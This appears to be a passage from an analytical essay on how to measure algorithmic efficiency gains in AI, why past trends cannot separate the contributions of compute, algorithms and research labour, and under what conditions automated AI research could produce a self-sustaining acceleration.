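| What single figure summarises the year? | Geometric mean | 2.9× |

The choice also affects how credit is divided between algorithms and compute. Measured in terms of the 2025 algorithms, effective compute rose tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. If we count the threefold growth in compute first, algorithms supply the remaining 3.3-fold gain, or 52% of the total on a log scale. If we count algorithms first, they supply a 2.5-fold gain, or 40%, and tripling compute then multiplies effective compute by 4, because the new algorithms use additional compute better. Taking the geometric mean of the two algorithmic gains gives algorithms 46%, which is also their Shapley value.

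Cunningham and colleagues assume in their model that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency improves capability as much as a 1% rise in compute, so scaling laws measure both effects. They warn that if algorithms help more at larger scales, scaling laws measure only the effect of compute. They ask laboratories for efficiency estimates at several scales to separate the two effects.

Evaluating a proposal to limit training runs requires measuring algorithmic progress at the limit. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The proposal also restricts algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall came from scaling up, progress under the cap would be slower and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Dependence on scale also makes it harder to hold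 algorithms back while training runs grow, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice. For example, even a badly built Transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

### Self-improvement with fixed compute

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI improves its own algorithms without more chips. Forecasters often judge its likelihood from the return to research, which they calculate from past growth in algorithmic efficiency. But compute was growing too, and some of the efficiency gains may have depended on that growth. With fixed compute, a new algorithm would deliver only the gain it provides at the existing scale.

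In Davidson's example, the difference between the new-scale and old-scale gains could reverse the forecast. Acceleration requires a return above 1. If research effort also tripled that year, the new-scale gain implies a return of 1.10, while the old-scale gain implies 0.83.

Forethought illustrates the effect with an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. As compute grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the Transformer.

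Davidson accepts that the bias exists but expects it to be small in the figures that matter, because he guesses that AI companies compare their new and old algorithms every few months. To check this with his example, suppose the year's improvement arrives evenly and the company measures it each quarter. Each comparison then covers a quarter of the change in algorithms and a quarter of the logarithmic growth in compute, so the discrepancy between scales is a sixteenth as large. Over four quarters, the discrepancies add up to a quarter of the original. Multiplying the quarterly gains together gives about 2.8 if the company always measures at the old scale and 3.0 if it always measures at the new one, instead of 2.5 and 3.3.

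This is a good defence of frequently updated internal estimates, if companies do make them that way, but it doesn't work for estimates that span many years. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. Their formula puts the gain from Chinchilla scaling at about 2.5-fold for a typical notable model of 2022. Multiplying these by the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts gives roughly 400-fold, or 1.7-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The remaining factor of about 8 in their 3,360-fold total came from using the same innovations in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration relies on the long-run estimate of Ho and colleagues, so scale dependence could considerably lower its estimate of the return to research.

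Frequent measurement also doesn't show whether researchers would keep finding new algorithms at the same rate if compute stopped growing. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues that the largest advances take substantial compute to discover and validate. Davidson had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hadn't slowed even though few runs were at the frontier. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. His reply shows why compute helps research, but it also suggests that a large laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could still find such algorithms. Compute would constrain automated researchers with small experiment budgets more, a case that Davidson and his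 colleague James Tillman discuss in a Forethought podcast.

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues sets out both the pessimistic case and an answer to it. The usual model is

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Their extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only while A is below T. With compute T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. If compute then doubled to 20, capability would rise to 400.

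Cunningham and colleagues point out that past algorithms might have favoured large scales for another reason. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that work well in large runs. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only at scales far beyond their reach, which they couldn't have tested anyway. A laboratory with fixed compute would have different incentives and might find algorithms that make ever better use of runs within its compute budget, as academic groups do to some extent today. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change.

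The argument weakens the case that progress will stall because past gains depended on scale, but it doesn't show that enough small-scale improvements exist. The yearly gain of 1.6- to 1.7-fold in reaching GPT-2's loss shows that methods for small runs can keep improving, though this is slower than most estimates for frontier models.

Forethought thinks scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, the set available at today's scale may be larger than earlier ones, and researchers have had little time to explore it. Forethought acknowledges that this is speculative. If it is right, low past gains at 10¹⁸ operations are weak evidence of how much can still be gained at 10²⁷.

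The evidence is also mostly about pretraining. Forethought suspects that the benefit of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers depends strongly on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes. No study has measured how that benefit changes with compute. The benefit of data filtering may instead shrink with scale, since one study Forethought cites found that filtering helps small runs but that the largest runs do best without it.

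These uncertainties strongly affect forecasts. In the simulations for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether fixed compute could sustain an acceleration, more than all the other parameters combined. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to correct for scale. In his example, the missing experiment is to train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 compute budget, a third of the compute used for the 2026 model.

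## Why past trends cannot settle the split

Few developers run such experiments, so analysts mostly rely on records of which models developers chose to train and which staff and chips they chose to pay for. These records are fairly good evidence of how fast AI has improved but much less useful for explaining why, because compute, algorithms and research staff have all grown together and developers did not make these choices at random.

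### Two fits to the same models

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and an analyst tries two ways of explaining the scores.

| Year | Training compute | Actual score | Fit A | Fit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 101 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5× | 113 | 114.5 | 113.5 |
| 2 | 13× | 125 | 124.5 | 125.5 |
| 3 | 79× | 141 | 140.5 | 139.5 |
| 4 | 251× | 151 | 152 | 152 |

In fit A, each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points and each year of better algorithms adds 4. In fit B, they add 5 and 10. Both fits miss the actual scores by 0.9 points on average. But compute accounts for 69% of the improvement in fit A and 23% in fit B. Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.8-fold a year in fit A and 100-fold a year in fit B. An ordinary regression would give a slope of 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 8, so it couldn't rule out either fit.

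Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Compute grew about fourfold every year, so a model's date almost determines its compute. The two fits differ only for models whose compute departs from that trend, and then by only a point. The scores are enough to estimate the total improvement well, at 13 points a year, but not to divide it between input growth and algorithmic efficiency.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for how much information is lost to collinearity. If two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating their effects is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². In the example ρ is 0.996, so the five models provide less than a tenth of one effective observation. Real datasets separate the effects better because developers of different sizes release models in the same year,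 but collinearity probably still contributes to intervals as wide as Ho and colleagues' 1.5- to 64-fold.

The research stage has a similar problem. Erdil and colleagues study a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−β) × (research effort)^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more effort goes in at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the return to research equals λ/β, and we can learn only that ratio from past data. American productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974, so by the rule of thumb, 67 years of data provide about three useful observations.

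The separate values of λ and β matter for forecasts. Whether both are 1 or both are 0.4, the return to research is 1 and the steady-growth history looks the same. But if AI suddenly increased research effort tenfold, progress would at first become 10 times faster if both values were 1 and 2.5 times faster if both were 0.4.

### Easy substitution or biased progress?

Whether AI research labour can make up for scarce experimental compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to researchers when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

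If σ is 0.5, a laboratory that starts with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally, would not quite double its research effort by increasing labour a hundredfold with the same compute, and no amount of labour could more than double it. If σ is 2, the same increase in labour would raise effort about 30-fold.

The natural way to estimate σ is to see how laboratories respond as compute gets cheaper. But their ratio of inputs also depends on technical change. With the constant-elasticity function and separate multipliers for the effectiveness of compute (a) and labour (b),

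ln(compute / researchers) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (σ − 1) × ln(a / b) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and compute per researcher quadruples. This could happen if σ is 2 and technical change favoured neither input, since 2² = 4. It could also happen if σ is 0.5 and technical change made labour eight times as effective relative to compute. In that case, the price change multiplies compute per researcher by only 1.4, and the other factor of 2.8 arises because more effective researchers each need more compute.

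Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) showed in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that this ambiguity is general. Without further assumptions, we can't identify from a single time series both how easily inputs replace each other and which of them technical change favours. Roughly, for almost any σ, some path of a and b would have produced the same output, inputs and prices. More years of data or more accurate measurement would not help, because the equation contains an unknown that changes every year.

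Many economists deal with this by assuming that a/b follows a steady time trend. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, object that this assumes the problem away. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, are more optimistic. In simulations, they could recover both unknowns under some conditions, and did best when they estimated the production function together with the equations for the firm's choice of inputs. But the designer of a simulation knows the form of the production function, which nobody knows for an AI laboratory. Technical change at these laboratories is also unlikely to have been steady, since coding agents have recently made researchers more productive without doing the same for experimental chips.

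### Developers choose their inputs

Developers had reasons for using unusually high or low compute for a model's date, so an analyst who concentrates on such models to escape collinearity faces another problem, called simultaneity. Economists face it when they study firms, which choose their inputs partly according to productivity that economists can't observe. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers credit Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, with first describing the problem.

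AI laboratories test methods in small runs and then give the most compute to the ones they expect to work. Suppose doubling compute adds 3 points to a model's score, and a new method adds 6 points at any scale. A laboratory trains one model with the old method on one unit of compute and another with the new method on four units. The models score 120 and 132. An analyst who knows only the compute and the scores will attribute all 12 points to the two doublings of compute and none to the new method, and will therefore estimate 6 points per doubling, twice the true figure.

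Whitfill's objection to the time-trend estimates is an instance of simultaneity. The bias can also go the other way if a laboratory with weak methods buys extra compute to keep up. Simultaneity affects the research stage too. If managers move staff to an area because they expect a breakthrough there soon, an analyst will credit the extra staff with progress, some of which would have happened without them.

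Economists often compare each firm only with itself, which removes permanent differences between firms. *Production Functions*, a survey of this work, concludes that researchers trying to avoid simultaneity have used thinner and thinner slices of data, which made other problems worse. This would be a serious drawback in AI, where outsiders may know a model's compute only to within a factor of two. An error of that size matters little when models differ a thousandfold in compute, but it can exceed the difference between one laboratory's successive models.

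Another remedy is an instrument, a variable that changes the inputs but affects the outcome in no other way. A late delivery of chips might qualify. However, if engineers responded to the delay by inventing methods that need less compute, the delay would affect the outcome through algorithms as well as inputs, so it would not be a valid instrument.

### Opposite answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their first specification, the inputs to research are people and raw compute, and they estimate σ from how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate is 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong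 substitutes.

In the second specification, the inputs are people and the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The constant x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the frontier size is just as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. This specification reflects the idea that a method for a huge model needs testing on something of comparable size. It gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

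The two specifications give different answers because the price of compute has fallen while the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen. If compute becomes half as expensive while frontier runs become ten times larger, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. This looks like substitution towards a cheaper input if the input is compute, or like continued buying of an indispensable input at a rising price if the input is experiments.

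| Version of the analysis | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but with different compute prices, the first specification gives 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. So the conclusion depends on how one prices chips, even within that specification.

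The weakest data are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies about nine times as much compute outside final training runs as in them. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time, because the regression's constant would absorb an error that stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio did change, the second estimate could be badly wrong, since they in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain its high R² of 0.98.

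The paper does not choose between the two specifications. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. Adding it changes the estimate completely. This result does not decisively support the second specification, because training compute has risen so steadily that including it is much like including a time trend. The trend could be picking up technical change that favoured one input, which neither specification allows for.

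### Borrowed ideas and delayed results

Forecasters can avoid estimating σ for the past by dividing efficiency growth by the growth of a single index of research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues do. Erdil and colleagues tested this shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with unusually good development records. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew 23% a year, so the shortcut gives a return to research of 2.4. Fitting Jones's law to the full series instead gives 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15.

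The shortcut is exact only if efficiency grows at a constant rate. With the fitted values of λ and β and growth rates like Stockfish's, efficiency's growth rate would be falling by about 17% a year. Part of the early progress came from ideas that were still easy to find, and the shortcut counts it as a lasting return to effort. Simultaneity may bias even the fitted estimate, because developers may have run more tests when progress looked promising. Erdil and colleagues found no suitable instrumental variable to correct for this.

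They also stress that nobody knows which research to count. For a chess engine, one could count those working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrower group usually grows faster in a young field, which makes research look less productive. The data could in principle show which measure predicts progress best, but they often can't show that any measure predicts it. For American productivity, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers has no effect at all (p = 0.13). Research may still have an effect, but belief in that effect has to rest on other evidence.

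Much of the research that improves a single laboratory's efficiency happens elsewhere. If the laboratory adopts a rival's published method and its efficiency doubles, the gain will appear to come from its own staff. Counting research across the whole industry removes this error only if the count includes everyone who contributed. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that language models use residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that owe much to work in computer vision, and that OpenAI often draws on academic research.

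Using continuous growth rates, Ho and Whitfill put the yearly growth of OpenAI's compute at 1.3, its staff at 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, research effort grows at 1.15 and the return to research is 0.96. If, for illustration, outside research supplies a third of the relevant effort and grows at only 0.3, total effort grows at 0.87 and the return rises to 1.27, which moves it from below the threshold for acceleration to above it. Ho and Whitfill expect academic inputs to grow more slowly than those of AI companies, so leaving out academic inputs probably biases the return downwards. They also note that some outside ideas may not work at frontier scale, which is a reason to give those ideas less weight.

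Most of the speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun also came from borrowed or adapted techniques, so comparing all of it with the entrants' own effort would greatly overstate how much they discovered.

Research can also take time to produce benefits. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that new general-purpose technologies require large investments, such as in software, training and reorganisation, which national accounts measure badly. At first, firms use labour and capital to build these intangible assets, but statisticians don't count the assets as output, so they underestimate productivity growth. Later, the assets help to produce measured output, but statisticians don't count them as inputs, so they overestimate productivity growth. After adjusting for assets related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level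 of American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

An AI laboratory makes similar investments when its staff build reinforcement learning environments or systems for running experiments. A constant delay doesn't distort the estimated return to research while everything grows steadily, but it does when the growth of effort changes. Suppose efficiency grows each year by the same factor as effort grew the year before, so the true return is 1.

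| Year | Growth of research effort | Growth of efficiency | Measured return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4× | 2× | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2× | 4× | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2× | 2× | 1.0 |

In year 2, an analyst would conclude that research productivity had halved, and in year 3 that it had quadrupled since the year before, perhaps because of AI. Laboratories that have recently expanded their use of AI research labour could be in either position.

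### What experiments would cost

Experiments break the link between compute and date by creating combinations of method and compute that developers would not have chosen. In the example at the start of this section, the developer could train a model using its year-0 method and year-4 compute. Fit A predicts that this model would score 136, while fit B predicts 112. A single run would easily distinguish the two fits, since both miss the actual scores by only about a point.

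A full experiment would train models using methods from several years, at several scales, and either hold the training text fixed or vary it separately. Gundlach and colleagues' scaling runs do this for small models, but cost limits how far others can extend it. At $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip and 25% utilisation, a run of 10²² operations costs about $22,000, and one of 10²⁵ costs about $22 million. Training one model with each of five old methods would cost about $110,000 at the smaller scale and $110 million at the larger one, not counting runs to tune each method. Ho and Whitfill see this as a major limitation, because only a few organisations can afford tests at frontier scale.

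Retraining shows what better algorithms contributed, but not what it took to discover them. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental compute. Randomisation removes simultaneity, since managers can no longer favour the projects they expect to succeed. But it also wastes resources, because some promising projects would get too little compute and some weak ones too much.

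Such a trial might also need more teams than any laboratory has. If the standard deviation of progress across teams is as large as the average progress, the usual sample-size rule requires about 180 teams in each group to detect a 30% difference reliably. Teams in the same laboratory also share discoveries, so a team with little compute could benefit from experiments run by a team with more, which would make compute look less important than it is.

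Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour instead of people, which would be cheaper. A laboratory could give many copies of an agent the same research problem, vary their working time and their compute for experiments, and prevent them from sharing results. This would measure how well compute combines with AI labour, which may differ from how well it combines with human researchers, but AI labour is the more relevant input for forecasting automated research. The trial's limited range is a harder problem. It would probably vary each input by a factor of two or ten, while an intelligence explosion could raise research labour by many orders of magnitude, and σ need not stay constant over that range.

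The survey of research managers is the cheapest option, and it can also provide evidence about substitution. In the earlier example, managers expected 1.3 times as much progress from doubling researchers and 1.5 times as much from doubling compute. If σ is 1, doubling both should give 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95 times as much. A higher answer would suggest that people and compute are complements, and a lower one that they are substitutes. Managers know about abandoned projects and waiting times for chips that no outside dataset records. But few of them have seen compute double while staff stayed the same, so their answers may be guesses based on the same history that outside analysts struggle to interpret.

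## When AI is both the product and a research input

Growth accounting treats inputs as if they came from outside the process it measures. That works for a farm's tractors, because the farm doesn't make them. But an AI laboratory's models now do some of its research, so part of the growth in its research effort comes from its own earlier discoveries. An analyst has to decide whether to count that part as input growth or attribute it to better algorithms.

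### Crediting inputs that technology produced

Economists have had the same debate about capital. Hulten describes an economy in which better technology raises output per worker by 6% a year. Investment keeps pace, so capital per worker also grows by 6%. If capital's share of income is one third, the ordinary calculation attributes 2 points of growth to capital and 4 to productivity. But capital per worker grew only because better technology raised output and people invested part of the increase, so technology was responsible for all 6 points.

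Hulten (1978) makes the same argument about intermediate inputs, such as the steel that carmakers buy, because they too are outputs of the economy.

One correction, named after Roy Harrod and Thomas Rymes, counts capital as an independent source of growth only if it grows faster than output. With constant returns to scale, this means dividing the ordinary residual by labour's share. In the example, the residual of 4 divided by two-thirds is 6. For Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan between 1966 and about 1990, the correction raises productivity's share of growth from about a third to nearly half. This mattered because several economists had concluded that these countries grew mainly by accumulating capital and labour, which would make their growth hard to sustain.

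Hulten still considers the ordinary residual a valid measure of how much more an economy can produce with the same machines and hours. The corrected version instead estimates how much of the growth would not have happened without better technology.

Suppose a laboratory's AI research labour grows 100-fold in a year because the laboratory uses 25 times as much compute to run models, and the models do four times as much research per unit of compute. We should count the full 100-fold increase when measuring how much effort the year's discoveries took. When measuring how much progress depended on better models, we should credit the fourfold part to whatever improved them, which is partly better algorithms and partly larger training runs. Some of the 25-fold increase may also be due to better models, if the laboratory ran more copies because the models had become more useful.

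The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding models rose a hundredfold in six months, which shows how quickly this input can grow. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, so much of the growth rate reflects a very low starting point. The figure also measures only compute, not how much useful research the models did with it.

### Three values for the return to research

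Suppose a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency triples in a year. Its staff doubles, its experimental compute triples and its AI research labour grows 100-fold. Over the year, these inputs account for 40%, 50% and 10% of research spending on average. Weighting each input's logarithmic growth by its share of spending gives

growth of research effort = 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln 100 = 1.29

Efficiency grew by ln 3, or 1.10, so the return to research is 1.10/1.29 = 0.85. An analyst without data on AI labour would rescale the other two shares to 44% and 56% and get a return of 1.20.

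| Treatment of AI research labour | Growth of research effort | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.5× | 1.20 |
| Only the 25-fold growth in compute counts | 3.2× | 0.96 |
| The full 100-fold growth counts | 3.6× | 0.85 |

The middle row follows the reasoning of Harrod and Rymes, because it leaves out effort that better models produced. It reasonably summarizes what the laboratory got for the inputs it bought. But a forecaster who then adds the effect of better models on research should use the last row, because the other two would count some of that effect twice.

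The 10% weight is also an average. If wages and the price of compute stayed the same, AI labour's share of spending must have risen from about 2% to 18% over the year. Using the start-of-year shares gives a return of 1.12, and using the end-of-year shares gives 0.69.

### Why the ratio needs steady growth

Jones's law, which the previous section used, shows when this ratio is meaningful. Write A for algorithmic efficiency, R for research effort, and g for a growth rate. The law is

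g_A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Taking logarithms gives

ln g_A = ln θ + λ × ln R − β × ln A

and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth of g_A = λ × g_R − β × g_A

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, so λ × g_R = β × g_A and

g_A / g_R = λ / β

This is why one can estimate the return to research without knowing λ or β separately.

When growth is not steady, there is an extra term:

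g_A / g_R = λ/β − (growth of g_A) / (β × g_R)

The ratio therefore understates the return while efficiency growth is speeding up and overstates it while efficiency growth is slowing down.

Suppose the true return in our example is 1, and that effort and efficiency both tripled every year until AI labour raised the growth of effort to 3.6-fold a year. At first, efficiency still triples each year, because its growth rate depends on the level of effort, which takes time to build up. The measured return drops to 0.85, although research is as productive as before. Half the gap closes in about 7 months if β is 1, but in about 18 months if β is 0.4, and past data can't show which value is closer. The figure of 1.20 has the same timing problem and also omits an input.

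Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable benchmark for the past, because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth. They don't expect it to hold if self-improvement begins to change the pace.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Now suppose the laboratory's staff and compute stay fixed, and research effort grows only because its models improve. If 1% higher efficiency leads to e% more research effort, then R is proportional to A^e, and Jones's law becomes

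g_A ∝ A^(λe − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λe is greater than β, which means that the return to research times e must exceed 1. Efficiency affects effort by making models more capable, so e is itself a product of two elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore write the condition as

return to research × (effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The first part is ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1, assuming that efficiency and effort both triple every year. The effort figure leaves out the recent surge in AI labour, partly on the grounds that the efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before that surge.

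The estimate for the last part is the ECI's slope of 6.5 points per unit of log compute, which assumes that better algorithms raise capability just as more compute does. The middle part must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

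To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading the uplift evenly over the 16 points gives ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point.

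The unit of capability doesn't affect the comparison, because both the threshold and the estimate would halve if Epoch AI doubled every ECI score. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by only about 0.56%, so the return to research would have to be about 1.8 for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

### What would change the result

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only the staff's output, but research also depends on experimental compute. If staff have a 40% weight, quadrupling their output raises research effort by a factor of 1.74, or about 3.5% per point instead of 9%. The calculation also mixes models, because the staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points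 are for Opus 4.8.

Acceleration depends on the current effect, though, and the average could be well below it. Suppose the uplift rose from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first 10 points, then to fourfold over the last 6. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last 6 points would have added 16%, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to have grown, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

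They also suggest estimating the effect from spending. If effort depends on the amount of useful AI labour, then

effort per ECI point = AI labour's share of research spending × extra useful AI labour per ECI point

Existing estimates of how far extra training compute can replace inference compute suggest a value of 0.15 to 0.3 for the second term. If AI labour accounts for 10% of research spending, each point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. That share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. But these estimates are old and combine studies of different tasks and models, so this calculation is no more reliable than the survey.

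The threshold is uncertain too. It equals the growth rate of research effort divided by 6.5 times the growth rate of efficiency, so we can recalculate it for other growth rates.

| Assumed yearly growth | Required rise in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Efficiency 3×, effort 3× (the published calibration) | 15% |
| Efficiency 10×, Epoch AI's best guess | 7% |
| Efficiency 3.5×, from METR's time horizon | 13% |
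| Efficiency 2.5×, for pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
| Efficiency 1.5×, for pretraining at small scale | 42% |
| Effort 3.6×, as in the example above | 18% |

Only the tenfold estimate brings the threshold below 9%. That estimate includes gains from better data, and laboratories buy some of that data from outside companies. If we credit those gains to research, we should also count the purchases as research effort, which would raise the threshold again. The low rate for small training runs matters most if compute stays fixed.

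Cunningham and colleagues' calibration also leaves out two feedback loops that could make acceleration easier. First, better methods for running models let the same chips supply more AI research labour. Second, more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for chips and data. This revenue loop resembles Hulten's induced capital and could sustain an acceleration even if algorithms stopped improving. But it is likely to be slower, and laboratories now rely more on investors than on revenue to pay for compute.

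### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

A single index of research effort implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

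Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, all of which people can do and some of which AI can do. He defines capability as the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of work it does per unit of inference compute on those tasks. If a model starts writing better code with the same inference compute, most people would call it more capable, but Tadepalli counts it as more efficient because it could already do the task. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would also count as more efficient.

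In his model, neither kind of improvement can sustain acceleration alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold everything up. With unlimited compute, research could reach at most

human researchers × (share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that could do half of all tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold.

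If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Suppose it employs 100 people and its compute does the work of 200 more. It can't do more research than 300 people could, even if AI can do nearly every task.

Progress therefore accelerates only if efficiency and capability both have a return above 1. The return for efficiency is the ratio from Jones's law, with yearly logarithmic growth of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff:

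0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both numbers involve debatable choices. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, three of them between 0.92 and 1.17. The fourth is 0.09, the part of past pretraining gains that doesn't depend on scale. Without it, the average would be 1.08 and the return 1.26. But if research input includes experimental compute, it grows at 1.15 and the return falls to 0.80. Leaving out AI labour could also make the return too high, though Tadepalli assumes AI did little of the research in the period he uses.

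Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that only people could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. These figures, together with σ, give a return of about 3.5 for capability.

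The estimate of how much work remains comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, which still exceeds 1. However, a model with a long time horizon on METR's tidy tasks may be unable to do shorter parts of a researcher's job.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range for each input, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. Efficiency had a return above 1 in 56% of the combinations, and capability did in 85%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published estimates.

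The result depends mainly on efficiency, which had the lower of the two returns in 80% of cases. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of cases in the fastest fifth.

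The model leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of it can't stop the modeled acceleration. Some of the growth rates also come from different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

### Starting from full automation

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI already does all AI research, which simplifies Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many equally good AI researchers, research effort doubles. The last two parts of the condition then multiply to 1, so progress accelerates if the return to research exceeds 1. They use the everyday definition of capability, which includes doing familiar tasks better as well as learning new ones.

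Forecasters can agree about the return to research but disagree about acceleration, partly because they start from different levels of automation. Suppose the return is 1.2. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 1% higher efficiency now leads to 0.56% more effort, so progress would slow down if outside inputs stopped growing. After full automation, the same return would be enough for progress to accelerate, unless a fixed supply of experimental compute held research back.

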